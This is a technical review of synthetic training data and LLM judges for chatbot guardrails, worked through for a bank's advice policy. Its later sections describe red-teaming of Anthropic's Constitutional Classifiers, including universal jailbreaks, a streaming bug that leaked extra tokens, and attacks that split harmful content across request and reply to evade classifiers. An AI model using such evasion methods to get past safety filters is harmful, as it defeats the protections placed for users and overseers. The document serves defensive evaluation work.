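Even a long policy can't give a judge rules for every case. Tamber and colleagues gave judges people's opinions about particular cases. They collected 3,516 annotations with written explanations from 599 people, covering 1,350 pairs of messages, and used them in two ways.

In one setup, an LLM judge compares new responses to a prompt after being given what people said about two earlier responses to the same prompt. In the other, a reward model is trained on those annotations and then judges without having them as input.

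The explanations made four frontier judges agree with one another much more, partly because they were all reading the same notes. Average kappa rose from 0.47 to 0.71 for leaks and from 0.25 to 0.44 for omissions. The researchers also carefully labelled 60 responses themselves. When judges saw notes on only the other response in the pair, their agreement with these labels improved less, from 0.45 to 0.54 for leaks and from 0.29 to 0.37 for omissions. Notes on the response itself raised agreement further, but a judge could then partly copy the answer.

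The researchers then used both methods as rewards to train small models. The table gives the share of responses that neither leaked nor omitted anything important.

| Model | Before training | Trained reward model | Judge with annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 18.9% | 25.8% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3% | 18.4% | 28.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 19.1% | 26.1% | 32.6% |

The judge began as a copy of the model in training, so its better results didn't come from using a stronger model. The reward models were also reasonably accurate, correctly predicting people's preferences on 77% to 83% of held-out pairs.

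However, the researchers trained the reward model without the omission labels and written explanations that the annotated judge used. The models trained on its scores learned to leak less partly by saying less, and omitted something important in about 60% of responses, compared with about 50% for those trained with the annotated judge. A reward model that also learned about omissions might have narrowed the gap. The final scores also came from LLM judges that had read human annotations, which may favour the models trained with a similar judge.

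The annotated judge needs human notes on each prompt it judges. The bank could use it to train its chatbot on a fixed list of questions, but not to choose between replies to a customer's new question. For that, the bank would need a trained reward model or a judge given notes on similar questions. The second option is closer to Skywork's retrieval method than to the method in *PrivacyAlign*.

### Biases that judges share

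Combining several judges removes errors that they make independently. It does little about errors they have in common.

Style can mislead reward models. RM-Bench, one of the seven benchmarks in the Skywork evaluation, pairs a correct response with a subtly wrong one and varies how polished each looks. The best earlier 70B reward model chose correctly 80.0% of the time when the styles matched, but only 54.0% when the wrong response was more polished. An older 27B model from Skywork fell from 71.9% to 42.1%, which is below chance. The new 8B model fell only from 95.0% to 86.5%, but the 0.6B model trained on the same data fell from 78.0% to 54.8%, so better data didn't fully protect the small model.

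People may also favour polished responses. The reward model trained on 100,000 Chatbot Arena votes averaged 58.4% on this benchmark, while the one trained on UltraFeedback averaged 71.8%. Collecting more public votes therefore probably wouldn't correct a judge's bias towards polish.

Length often correlates with style, and Mahmoud and colleagues found that training with rubric rewards made answers longer and less accurate. The bank can measure the judge's bias toward length by comparing how often the judge and the bank's staff prefer the longer reply. If staff prefer it in 52% of pairs and the judge prefers it in 70%, the judge favours length too much, even if overall agreement looks fine.

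Position bias, where a judge favours whichever response appears first or last, is easier to handle. Tamber and colleagues scored every pair in both orders and averaged the results, which doubles the number of judgements. Liu and colleagues randomised the order, which turns the bias into random errors that a reward model can mostly tolerate.

A judge may also prefer text it wrote itself, as Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found in 2024. Berlin and Swanda cite this result as a reason to use models from different companies. This bias matters to the bank if the same model runs the chatbot and labels its replies. A judge from another company would avoid it, but may well also prefer polished answers.

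### Dividing the work

The obvious argument for machine labels is that they cost less. In a sample budget, Liu and colleagues assume $0.50 for a human-verified pair, $0.05 for an LLM label guided by human examples and $0.01 for automatic filtering. They also found LLMs with tools more reliable than non-expert annotators on mathematics and code. When the bank changes its policy, it can relabel everything overnight with an LLM, whereas Berlin and Swanda argue that retraining human annotators after every revision would cost too much.

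People are harder to replace where their judgement helps define the right answer. Tamber and colleagues argue that this is true of privacy, since a disclosure is a violation partly because people consider it one. For investment advice, however, the bank's policy defines what is forbidden, so a few people who know the policy well would help the bank more than hundreds of strangers. Their most useful work may be finding cases where the policy gives the wrong answer.

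Two compliance officers could independently label a few hundred requests and replies, with a one-line reason for each, and amend the policy wherever they disagree. LLM judges could label the rest, with the most similar human-labeled examples in the prompt. The officers would then review the cases where the judges disagree, along with a random sample of those where they all agree, because judges with a shared bias can agree on the wrong label. When the policy changes, the officers should update their own examples before the judges relabel the data, because outdated examples in the prompt would lead the judges to apply the old policy.

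## Tests on real inputs

Accurate labels are of limited use if the requests they describe are unlike the ones customers send. A filter can be less accurate on real inputs because the wording is different. A generator might write "Should I move my savings into the Global Equity Fund?", while a customer types "global eq fund any good rn". Customers can also shift the policy boundary by raising cases that nobody considered when writing the policy, such as asking whether the chatbot agrees with a newspaper's share tip, and this makes the filter less accurate too. Forbidden requests may make up half of a synthetic test set but perhaps only one in a thousand real requests. This lower prevalence means that a larger share of the filter's blocks are mistakes, even if it is as accurate as before on both forbidden and permitted requests.

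### Near-perfect scores on generated prompts

Singapore's Government Technology Agency built its off-topic filter without any user data. Chua and colleagues first defined "off-topic" and listed edge cases, such as very short prompts and prompts in several languages. GPT-4o then wrote the examples, with random seed words and a wide range of system prompts to keep them varied. It produced more than two million pairs, and the team used about 17,000 of them for training and validation.

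One of the two trained classifiers, a cross-encoder, reads the system prompt and the user's prompt as a single text. The other, a bi-encoder, converts each into an embedding separately and then compares them. On the held-out synthetic test, the cross-encoder had an F1 of 0.99 and the bi-encoder 0.97. Measuring the similarity of two off-the-shelf embeddings gave 0.59, so training clearly helped. But GPT-4o mini also scored 0.97 without training for this task, which suggests that the test was fairly easy.

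The classifiers did nearly as well on prompts from Gemini, Claude and Llama. (The paper reports an F1 of 0.99 for the bi-encoder on Llama's prompts, but its reported precision of 0.97 and recall of 0.90 give an F1 of 0.93.) These results don't show how well the classifiers work on prompts written by people, because language models given similar instructions may all write similarly tidy questions and leave out the same kinds of request.

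The team also paired prompts from outside benchmarks with random system prompts.

| Test | Measure | Cross-encoder | Bi-encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out synthetic prompts | F1 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| JailbreakBench | F1 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| HarmBench | Recall | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| TrustLLM | Recall | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| Localised harmful prompts | Recall | 0.74 | 0.86 |

The cross-encoder did better than the other model on synthetic data but worse on all the other data, so a team that used the synthetic test to choose between the two would probably have picked the wrong one for catching harmful prompts.

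It's hard to conclude much more from these benchmarks. The last three consist mostly of harmful prompts, so a filter that blocked everything would have near-perfect recall. JailbreakBench also includes harmless prompts, but these are usually off-topic too when paired with a random system prompt, so an ideal off-topic filter would flag nearly all of them and score poorly. The bi-encoder still separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones quite well (area under the ROC curve of 0.92), so it was apparently responding to something besides topic.

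The agency has used the off-topic filter internally since September 2024 and has applied the same method to other problems, such as chatbots that reveal their system prompts. This is some evidence that the filter is useful, but Chua and colleagues published no scores on real queries. They recommend sampling and labelling queries after launch, then retraining the filter on them to correct for biases in the synthetic data.

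### Why a synthetic score is no guarantee

If the bank's generator never writes requests that mix English with another language, a synthetic test can't show that a filter fails on them. Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, prove a general version of this. If a type of classifier is flexible enough, some version of it is almost optimal on synthetic data and almost as bad as possible on the real inputs that the generator doesn't cover. This can happen even when the synthetic and real distributions are very close by a standard measure of distance. More synthetic data can't rule it out, because none of it would fall in the uncovered region.

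One study tested classifiers on 32,200 images from four image generators, made as counterparts to real photographs. One deliberately constructed classifier had an error rate of at most 0.5% on the generated images and 99.25% on the real ones. Ordinary training doesn't usually produce such a classifier. Across a range of normally trained models, those with lower error on synthetic images also tended to have lower error on real ones. A synthetic test can therefore help a team discard bad filters, but it can't prove that a filter will work on real inputs. The experiments used images, so the relationship may be stronger or weaker for text.

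The theory is more hopeful when neither the classifier's output nor the correct answer changes abruptly between similar inputs. The extra error then depends on how many real inputs lie too far from any synthetic example. The bank could get a rough idea of this before launch by embedding a few thousand customer emails and reading the ones with no close synthetic neighbour. But the proofs assume that the same rule determines the labels of real and synthetic inputs, so they don't cover cases where customers expose a gap in the policy.

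### Real queries at JPMorgan

*Fence*, from JPMorgan Chase, evaluates two filters on test sets that contain only real queries with human labels. The Singapore study has no such test. One filter in *Fence* blocks off-topic questions to a chatbot about a cash management product, and the other blocks prompt injection (text that tries to override the system's instructions) in a search engine for financial reports.

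The synthetic training data came from a loop of language models. A generator reads some harmless real queries and a description of the guardrail, then writes queries that violate it. A discriminator sees one real and one synthetic query, guesses which is synthetic and explains why. The software summarises which features gave the synthetic queries away and which fooled the discriminator, and an optimiser rewrites the generator's prompt to use more of the features that fooled it. The loop ends after a set number of rounds, or earlier if the optimiser predicts little further improvement.

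The team also tried optimising the discriminator's prompt, but after one revision the prompt described real queries as safe and synthetic ones as harmful. That was true of this data, so the discriminator could tell them apart by harmful content instead of unnatural wording. The team went back to a fixed prompt.

The finished filters could take a similar shortcut. Every violation in their training data is synthetic and every harmless query is real, so a filter could learn to tell machine-written text from human text. This would work perfectly in training but fail on a test where people wrote every query. Making synthetic queries harder to distinguish from real ones should make the shortcut less useful.

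The table compares two versions of a one-billion-parameter Gemma model, one trained on data from the full loop and the other on data from a single pass of the generator. The first row is calculated from the sizes of the two test sets. One had 154 safe and 46 off-topic queries, and the other had 467 safe queries and 114 injections.

| Filter | Off-topic: macro F1 | Off-topic: accuracy | Injection: macro F1 | Injection: accuracy |
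|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "safe" | 0.44 | 77% | 0.45 | 80% |
| Gemma, no training | 0.44 | 77% | 0.45 | 80% |
| GPT-5.2 with a prompt | 0.45 | 72% | 0.73 | 78% |
| Gemma, one-pass data | 0.45 | 73% | 0.86 | 92% |
| Gemma, full loop | 0.66 | 76% | 0.92 | 95% |

The off-topic test had 200 queries, of which 46 were off-topic and 154 were safe. A filter that always answered "safe" would be 77% accurate, slightly better than the filter trained with the full loop, but it would catch no off-topic queries. The trained filter has a higher macro F1, but its score of 0.66 is not good. Together, its accuracy and macro F1 imply that it caught about 22 of the off-topic queries and blocked about 24 of the safe ones.

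The one-pass filter's macro F1 of 0.45 is barely better than always answering "safe". This could mean that the filter learned to recognise synthetic text, or that the one-pass queries were poor examples of off-topic questions. The size of the loop's advantage on off-topic queries is uncertain because the test had only 46 violations. Its advantage on injections is smaller but was measured on a larger test.

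Prompt injections may be easier to detect because many contain recognisable commands. The injection filter also had twice as much training data, and half of its synthetic violations were general injections rather than specific to the search engine. The team had another model write GPT-5.2's prompt to avoid favouring either side, so GPT-5.2 might have done better with a carefully written prompt.

A team with no users couldn't follow this method exactly, because it started with 500 harmless queries from the search engine's logs and 250 from the chatbot's production data. But a short pilot might supply 250 harmless queries. The paper gives a ban on financial advice as an example of a rule for a bank's chatbot, but it doesn't test such a rule.

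### Health advice in production data

Backprompting, IBM's method for output filters, replaces an existing passage with a language model's reply to a question that the passage might have answered. Cheng and colleagues started with 2,747 passages from medical research literature that contained health advice, but only 18% of the resulting replies were labelled as advice, so copying the original labels would have mislabelled most of them.

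The researchers instead grouped similar replies and had a person label only the central one in each group. When they checked two random replies per group, most of the errors were health-related texts labeled as advice even though they recommended nothing. The bank should expect the same kind of error with replies that explain a fund's risks.

Cheng and colleagues trained a 400-million-parameter filter in two stages. The first stage combined existing health datasets with synthetic text on general subjects, to teach the filter to ignore the irrelevant material that makes up most real traffic. The second stage used only synthetic replies generated from passages with health advice.

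They tested it on HeAL, a benchmark of 402 texts, and on 5,000 samples of real production data. HeAL has 241 texts that contain health advice, and the production data has eight. They didn't report how many of those eight each filter caught, so the last column gives an estimate based on the published accuracy and false-positive rates.

| Training data | Accuracy on HeAL | False-positive rate in production | Misses among the eight |
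|---|---|---|---|
| Existing datasets only | 81.3% | 3.88% | 1 or 2 |
| Synthetic versions only | 82.1% | 2.46% | 0 |
| First stage only | 75.6% | 0.70% | 3 |
| Both stages | 85.3% | 2.86% | 0 |

On HeAL, the two-stage filter beat GPT-4o, which scored 81.6%, while the first-stage filter came last. In production, the first-stage filter raised by far the fewest false alarms, about 35 against 143 for the two-stage filter, and Cheng and colleagues call it their best set-up there. However, it seems to have missed three of the eight pieces of health advice, while the two-stage filter caught them all. Which filter is better depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm.

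Accuracy hides this choice. A filter that never flagged anything would be right on 4,992 of the 5,000 samples, or 99.84%, which is higher than the 99.24% reached by the best of these filters. Eight violations are also too few to measure recall. A filter that catches only 70% of health advice would still catch all eight about 6% of the time.

The false-positive rates are more reliable because they come from nearly 5,000 permitted texts. The filter trained only on synthetic text had a lower rate than the one trained only on existing datasets, although the two were almost tied on HeAL. This supports the idea behind backprompting, that an output filter should train on model-written text. The production samples came from one continuous period, so another month might look different. Cheng and colleagues suggest using the method for financial advice too, which would suit the bank's output filter,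 but they haven't tested it for that purpose.

### When violations are rare

If violations are rare enough, even an excellent filter will be wrong most of the times it blocks something. Let $r$ be its recall, $f$ its false-positive rate and $\pi$ the prevalence of violations. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose the bank's input filter has 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. In a balanced test of 100,000 requests, it would catch 49,500 violations and wrongly flag 500 permitted requests. In the same volume of traffic where one request in 1,000 violates the policy, it would catch 99 violations and wrongly flag 999 permitted requests.

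| | Balanced test | One in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden requests | 50,000 | 100 |
| Forbidden and blocked | 49,500 | 99 |
| Permitted requests | 50,000 | 99,900 |
| Permitted but blocked | 500 | 999 |
| Precision | 99% | 9% |

The filter still recognises both kinds of request equally well as before, but there are so many permitted requests that the 1% it wrongly flags far outnumber the violations. F1 falls from 0.99 to 0.17 for the same reason, so F1 scores from tests with different shares of violations aren't comparable. IBM's two-stage filter is a real example. Of the about 151 texts it flagged, eight contained health advice, so its precision was about 5%.

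A precision of 9% may be acceptable. Only one permitted request in a hundred is blocked, and if the chatbot responds by offering the factsheet, the customer loses little. It would be a much bigger problem if staff had to review every blocked request, because they would see ten harmless requests for every real violation.

For half of the filter's blocks to be correct at this prevalence, its false-positive rate would need to be about 0.1%. A test with 200 permitted requests can't confirm a rate that low. Even with no false positives, the bank would need to test about 3,000 permitted requests to be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.1%. Real permitted text is easier to find before launch than real violations. The bank could run the filter on several thousand customer emails and have staff read only the ones it flags. This would give a useful estimate, even though emails are not chatbot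 requests.

The calculation assumes that recall and the false-positive rate stay the same in real traffic. A synthetic test of mostly near-miss examples may overstate the false-positive rate for customers who ask about opening hours. If real customers use unfamiliar wording, the test could instead understate the rate.

### New formats and new policies

The bank might later let its chatbot carry out transactions, or split the work among several AI agents. Its filter would then have to read logs of tool use as well as chat messages, which is a bigger change than a new style of wording.

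In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tried to train one small filter to handle all of these formats. They took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets and had a language model turn each into a longer conversation, logs of an agent using tools, and logs of several agents working together. For example, a leak of private data might appear as a chatbot's reply in one version and as an agent ignoring a privacy flag in another. The final dataset has 8,482 examples. The paper describes the training data as entirely synthetic, but the original prompts and replies came from the public datasets.

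The filter starts as Qwen3Guard, a guardrail with 600 million parameters. Besides the usual classification loss, training includes a term that pulls together the model's internal representations of the same case in different formats. Another term compares the model's confidence when classifying one version of a case with how well it classifies the others, and penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence.

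| Test | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|
| ATBench: agent logs in an unfamiliar format | 9.8 | 66.4 |
| PolicyGuardBench: agent logs checked against a policy | 4.3 | 64.8 |
| DynaBench: conversations checked against a policy | 56.7 | 74.9 |
| ToxicChat: prompts from real conversations | 74.7 | 74.6 |

Removing the term that aligns different versions of a case lowered the average F1 on the first three tests by 20.5 points, so adding data in more formats was not enough alone. Removing the single-agent logs from training lowered the score by about four points on each of the first two tests, while removing the user prompts made almost no difference.

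The gains are large partly because the original model missed nearly all the violations in agent logs. A very crude filter can also reach an F1 of around 65. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025), which introduced PolicyGuardBench, describes it as a balanced set of 59,997 pairs of logs and policies. If "balanced" means that half the pairs are violations, a filter that flagged everything would have an F1 of 66.7, slightly higher than the trained model's.

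None of the three tests with large gains uses ordinary user traffic, either. *DynaGuard* (2025), which introduced the DynaBench test set, describes it as 543 handcrafted dialogues. ToxicChat contains real prompts, but the filter didn't improve on it. Pham and colleagues' results are therefore evidence that synthetic data can help a filter work on new formats, but they provide little evidence on whether it helps with real users in a familiar format.

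Their experiment with thresholds may be more useful to the bank. They set a confidence threshold on held-out training cases so that the filter would decide at least 80% of cases itself and pass the rest to a person or a stronger model. Without the confidence term in training, the filter decided only 34% to 42% of cases on the three new tests, so a bank that sized its review team from the synthetic data could have had about three times as many cases to review as it planned for. With the term, the filter decided 73% to 78% of cases, but it made more mistakes on the cases it decided.

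Changes in policy need a different kind of test. *LPG* (2026) uses a modified version of DynaBench that varies the phrasing and order of the rules, and includes cases where a change to the active rules flips the correct label. A filter that has only learned to recognise alarming content will keep returning "unsafe" after such a change. The bank could run a similar test by keeping the retiree's question about the Global Equity Fund fixed and switching between the two versions of the policy. This works only for a filter that receives the policy along with the request. A classifier with one policy built into its weights would need new labels and retraining to apply a different one.

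### What a fair comparison holds fixed

The Singapore filter's 0.99 on synthetic data can't be compared with its scores on outside benchmarks, or with JPMorgan's 0.66 on real off-topic queries, to measure the synthetic-to-real gap. The Singapore benchmarks test for harmful prompts instead of off-topic ones, and the JPMorgan study has a different policy, model, measure and share of violations.

To measure the gap for one filter, the bank would test it on synthetic and real requests at the same threshold. The same officers should label both sets under the same version of the policy, without being told which requests are synthetic. The bank should compare recall and false-positive rates, which don't depend directly on prevalence as precision and F1 do. It should also compare synthetic near misses with real ones, because a real sample full of easy requests, such as questions about lost cards,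 would make the filter look better than it is.

A separate experiment would measure how much worse a filter performs when trained on synthetic data instead of real data. The bank would train one copy of a model on real data and another on the same amount of synthetic data, then test both on the same examples. Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) come closest to this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*. They trained classifiers to judge whether a comment is toxic and to recognise text that is outside that task. The out-of-scope training examples came either from an existing dataset or from Llama 3, in similar numbers. The table gives the share of out-of-scope texts that each classifier wrongly accepted when its threshold was set to accept 95% of in-scope texts.

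| Out-of-scope text | Existing training data | Synthetic training data |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 0% | 0% |
| Programming problems | 0% | 0% |
| Film reviews | 0.1% | 10.2% |
| Toxic and harmless statements from ToxiGen | 4.8% | 12.7% |

Synthetic data worked perfectly for subjects far from the classifier's task and noticeably worse for closer ones. A second classifier, for harmful chatbot replies, showed a similar pattern. Replacing existing examples with synthetic ones raised the share of replies wrongly accepted from 22.0% to 55.8% on one set about other kinds of harm, and from 50.6% to 66.4% on another.

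The comparison somewhat favours the existing data, because those training examples came from the same datasets as the tests. A team would rarely have training data that matches its users so closely. The tests also used public datasets instead of an application's traffic, and ToxiGen is machine-generated. The result still makes sense for the bank, because synthetic examples are probably good enough to teach its filter that a request for Python code is off-topic, but less reliable for separating investment advice from a product question.

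Abbas and colleagues ran a similar comparison for a reward model that was good at ranking chat replies but poor at ranking answers to reasoning problems. They added a small classifier to detect the reasoning problems, so that developers could ignore the reward model's scores on them. The classifier was right 95.2% of the time when trained on existing examples and 94.8% when trained on synthetic ones. This comparison also involved distant subjects, since mathematics and code are easy to tell apart from ordinary chat. A bank whose reward model scored answers about fees reliably, but not answers about pensions, would have more trouble detecting the pension questions.

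## Red teaming and production records

Unlike a fixed test set, red teaming measures how well a safeguard works against people who reword blocked requests and try again. Production records measure how often it interferes with other users' requests. Anthropic has published both kinds of evidence for several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which makes these guardrails the best-documented case of training on mostly synthetic data.

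The classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the stakes are far higher than a bank's. Sharma, Tong and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks, strategies that reliably get detailed answers to the vast majority of harmful questions in a domain. They reason that building a weapon takes many steps and that a non-expert would need reliable help with most of them.

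### How Anthropic made the training data

The written policy lists harmful and harmless categories. In the version for chemical weapons, the harmful list covers acquiring, producing and weaponising the most tightly controlled chemicals. The harmless list includes ordinary chemistry, such as how batteries work, and everyday subjects such as gardening. It also includes requests that are harmful but unrelated to chemistry, such as making a fake ID. The classifier is meant to detect only chemical weapons content, and without such examples it might learn to flag any harmful request.

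A "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, writes queries for every category and then writes harmful and harmless replies to them. Another language model filters out accidental refusals. The developers augment this data by translating and paraphrasing it, varying the system prompt, and disguising queries with known jailbreak techniques, sometimes several at once. They also add harmless queries and replies from outside contractors, and use no production data for this pool.

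The developers added automated red teaming to the prototype, using a model to generate new attacks from descriptions of known ones. This improved the prototype, but they left it out of their next system because its supposedly harmless examples were too close to the forbidden categories and made the labels noisier. Apple's generator had a similar problem when it learned to write unsafe prompts under a "safe" label. Sharma and colleagues recommend checking that each generated attack gets a harmful response from the helpful-only model.

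### Stopping a reply midway

Anthropic trained one classifier to filter inputs and another to filter outputs. Chatbots usually display a reply as they generate it, so the output classifier produces a new score after every token, and the software stops the reply as soon as a score passes the threshold.

Suppose the bank's chatbot writes, "The exit fee is 1%. Honestly, you should stay invested." Only the second sentence breaks the policy, but the training label $y$ covers the whole reply. If $p_t$ is the classifier's probability, after $t$ tokens, that the full reply will turn out to be harmful, the loss for a reply of $T$ tokens is

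$$L = \lambda L_{\text{next}} + \sum_{t=1}^{T} L_{\text{CE}}(y, p_t)$$

$L_{\text{CE}}$ is the same cross-entropy loss that the bank's input filter uses, applied here at every token. $L_{\text{next}}$ is the ordinary next-token prediction loss. It acts as a regulariser, which discourages overfitting, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

In use, one high score ends the reply, so the score that matters is the highest so far. Training on that maximum from the start would be unstable, because only the highest-scoring token would affect the weights. The developers therefore blend the two. If $z_t$ is the classifier's raw score at token $t$, then

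$$p_t = (1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_t) + \omega \max_{s \le t} \sigma(z_s)$$

where $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training.

Classifiers that scored every token were somewhat less accurate than those that generated their verdict as text. Anthropic used the text-generating design only for inputs because it was harder to combine with streaming.

The loss also handles harmless openings badly. If two training replies both begin "The exit fee is 1%" and only one goes on to give advice, training pushes the score for the shared opening towards 0.5, as it does for the words that a near-miss pair shares, even though the opening is harmless. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, largely remove this problem for a later classifier by weighting the tokens unequally:

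$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}$$

Here $\bar z_t$ is the average score over the last 16 tokens, which stops a single odd token from triggering a block, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on high scores. The table gives the average loss for a reply with just three scores, −3, −3 and 4, with $\tau$ set to 1, the value the researchers used.

| True label of the reply | Equal weights | Unequal weights |
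|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.04 | 0.02 |
| Harmless | 1.37 | 4.01 |

The classifier now receives almost no penalty for treating the opening of a harmful reply as harmless, while the penalty for a false alarm at the end of a harmless reply is about three times as large as before. These penalties suit a filter that can end a reply with a single flag.

Stopping a reply midway works only if the classifier acts before the reply reveals harmful information. In a test of 10,000 attacks on the first paper's later system, a language model used as a grader judged that 117 replies had revealed harmful information before the classifier stopped them. The software around the classifier can also fail. During red teaming of the prototype, one apparent universal jailbreak was actually a bug that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier raised a flag. The bank should therefore attack the finished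 application as well as test its classifier.

### The prototype

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack the prototype, and about 183 actively took part. Participants tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions for a reward of up to $15,000. They knew how the system was built, and most could revise their submission once after learning which answers had passed. The researchers estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417), so they describe it as more than 3,000 hours.

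None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chatbot. A filter that refused everything would survive any red teaming, so this result is weak evidence that a usable filter could do the same.

Individual questions were also much easier than the full set. More than 30 reports got at least half the detail on the easiest question, compared with four on the hardest. Some of these successes may be overstated because attackers could score points on the grading rubric with very long answers.

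Anthropic may be able to tolerate an attacker's partial success. In a simplified model of a 50-step process, a non-expert with the best red teamer's results would still be about 100,000 times less likely to succeed than one with an unguarded model. This reasoning doesn't apply to the bank, because a single reply telling a customer to sell breaks its policy. The bank should measure how often attackers succeed on each question rather than whether one trick works on all of them.

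The researchers later replayed a sample of the red teamers' prompts against different combinations of safeguards. About 14% succeeded against the model's own safety training, 2% with an added input classifier and 0.5% with both classifiers. An improved pair of classifiers lowered the success rate further while refusing about 1.74% of production traffic. However, the attackers wrote those prompts to beat the old system. A replay can check that an update hasn't reintroduced an old vulnerability, but it can't measure what people would try against the new system.

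### The later system

The paper's other system has smaller classifiers and a different policy, limited to chemical weapons. Nobody attacked it by hand in that study.

| | Prototype | Later system |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Attackers | People, for an estimated 3,000 hours or more | 5,681 held-out synthetic attacks |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | Over 95% blocked, against 14% with no classifiers |
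| Refusals on Claude.ai | About 44% of traffic | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |

The held-out attacks used disguises that were absent from the training data, and some were entirely new. This makes them a harder test than a random split. However, the researchers chose the thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible in their jailbreak dataset, so the 95% may be slightly too high if the held-out attacks influenced that choice.

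They also capped false refusals using real conversations from WildChat and a benchmark of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, so real text helped set the thresholds even though most of the training data were synthetic.

The rise in refusals amounts to about 19 of the 5,000 real conversations sampled. Anthropic's web page on the research, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), describes the rise as not statistically significant. The classifiers also increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

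Refusals were much more common near the policy's boundary. On WildChat conversations about chemistry, the main model refused 3.6% of queries and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of questions from a general chemistry exam and 26% of the questions in a very difficult set. The bank should therefore calculate a separate refusal rate for permitted questions about funds.

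### What the data contributed

Sharma and colleagues also changed the training data one part at a time. They kept the contractors' pool and found that including the examples generated from the harmless policy improved robustness to attacks by more than 40%. Harmless examples help a filter catch harmful requests because the comparison holds false refusals fixed. A classifier that gives harmless chemistry questions high scores needs a higher threshold to avoid refusing them, and a higher threshold lets more attacks through.

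Removing any one group of permitted examples (ordinary chemistry, everyday subjects or unrelated harms) also made the classifiers worse, and no single group mattered most for both classifiers. This is good evidence for using a varied set of permitted examples, though it doesn't show what share of the data each group should make up.

In Anthropic's tests, more data helped substantially, and more kinds of augmentation generally helped too. At Apple, extra synthetic prompts gave no consistent gain. The results may differ because Anthropic tested against disguised attacks, which vary endlessly, so training on each added disguise prepares the classifier for others. If so, extra data would help the bank more with catching deliberate attacks than with ordinary questions about funds.

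Synthetic data can also help after an attack succeeds. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a test in which developers split about 16,000 red-team prompts by date, used language models to write variations on the earlier attacks, and retrained a classifier on the variations. The success rate of the later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Retraining took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluation another hour or two, though deployment could take days.

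However, false positives on difficult biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Both halves of the attacks came from the same red-teaming programme, so later attackers may have reused earlier ideas. This is still a promising use of synthetic data, because a handful of real failures gives the generator specific examples to imitate.

### The public challenge

For a week in February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to break a version of the system. The challenge had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic counts 339 participants who passed at least the first level, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of effort.

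Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two days, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another had come close. According to Anthropic's safeguards report, the successful participants each needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and 50 on average.

Participants had an automated grader that told them whether an answer was good enough, which a real attacker would lack. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in production it could have patched them. The winning answers contained less detail than an unguarded model's answers on seven of the eight questions, but participants moved on once an answer passed, so they might have been able to extract more.

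In the automated test, no single disguise got answers to all ten questions, and Sharma and colleagues took this as a sign that the classifiers might stop universal jailbreaks. People found one within a week, which weakens that inference. The prototype had withstood a similar number of hours of red teaming, but with different classifiers, questions and participants, and far more refusals. Thousands of hours without a failure may therefore be weak evidence about the next version or the next group of attackers.

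The same caution applies to the classifiers that Anthropic put into production that May. They were smaller than those in the challenge and had a lower target for false positives, and Anthropic acknowledges that they might be less robust. They stopped 98.3% of the successful attacks from an earlier bounty programme, compared with 93.1% for the prototype, but this test also replayed old attacks.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

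Further testing showed that attackers could evade separate classifiers for requests and replies by spreading or disguising harmful content so that neither the request nor the reply looked harmful alone. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which checks each part of the reply together with the conversation that led to it.

They then reduced the compute required by using a cascade. A lightweight classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more compute-intensive classifier. A flag at the first stage doesn't lead directly to a refusal, so many false alarms are acceptable there. About 10% of traffic reached the second stage.

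In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the main model has already computed while writing its reply. The probe adds almost no compute, and it escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. For escalated exchanges, the system combines the two scores.

The table counts "high-risk" attacks, which got the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. Compute is relative to the system with separate classifiers.

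| System | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Compute | Production refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The gain in robustness is less certain than the reduction in compute, which is large and easy to measure. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four high-risk attacks, and the red teamers found one. If the two systems were equally robust and the attempts independent, chance would produce a gap this favourable to the final system about 15% of the time. Anthropic also changed the rewards and half the questions between campaigns, which makes the counts harder to compare.

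Most of these gains seem to come from the architecture. All the systems learned from similar synthetic data, and the exchange classifier was an input classifier applied to the whole conversation. It was also larger than the old output classifier, so model size may explain part of its advantage. The cascade's savings came partly from newer models and more efficient software.

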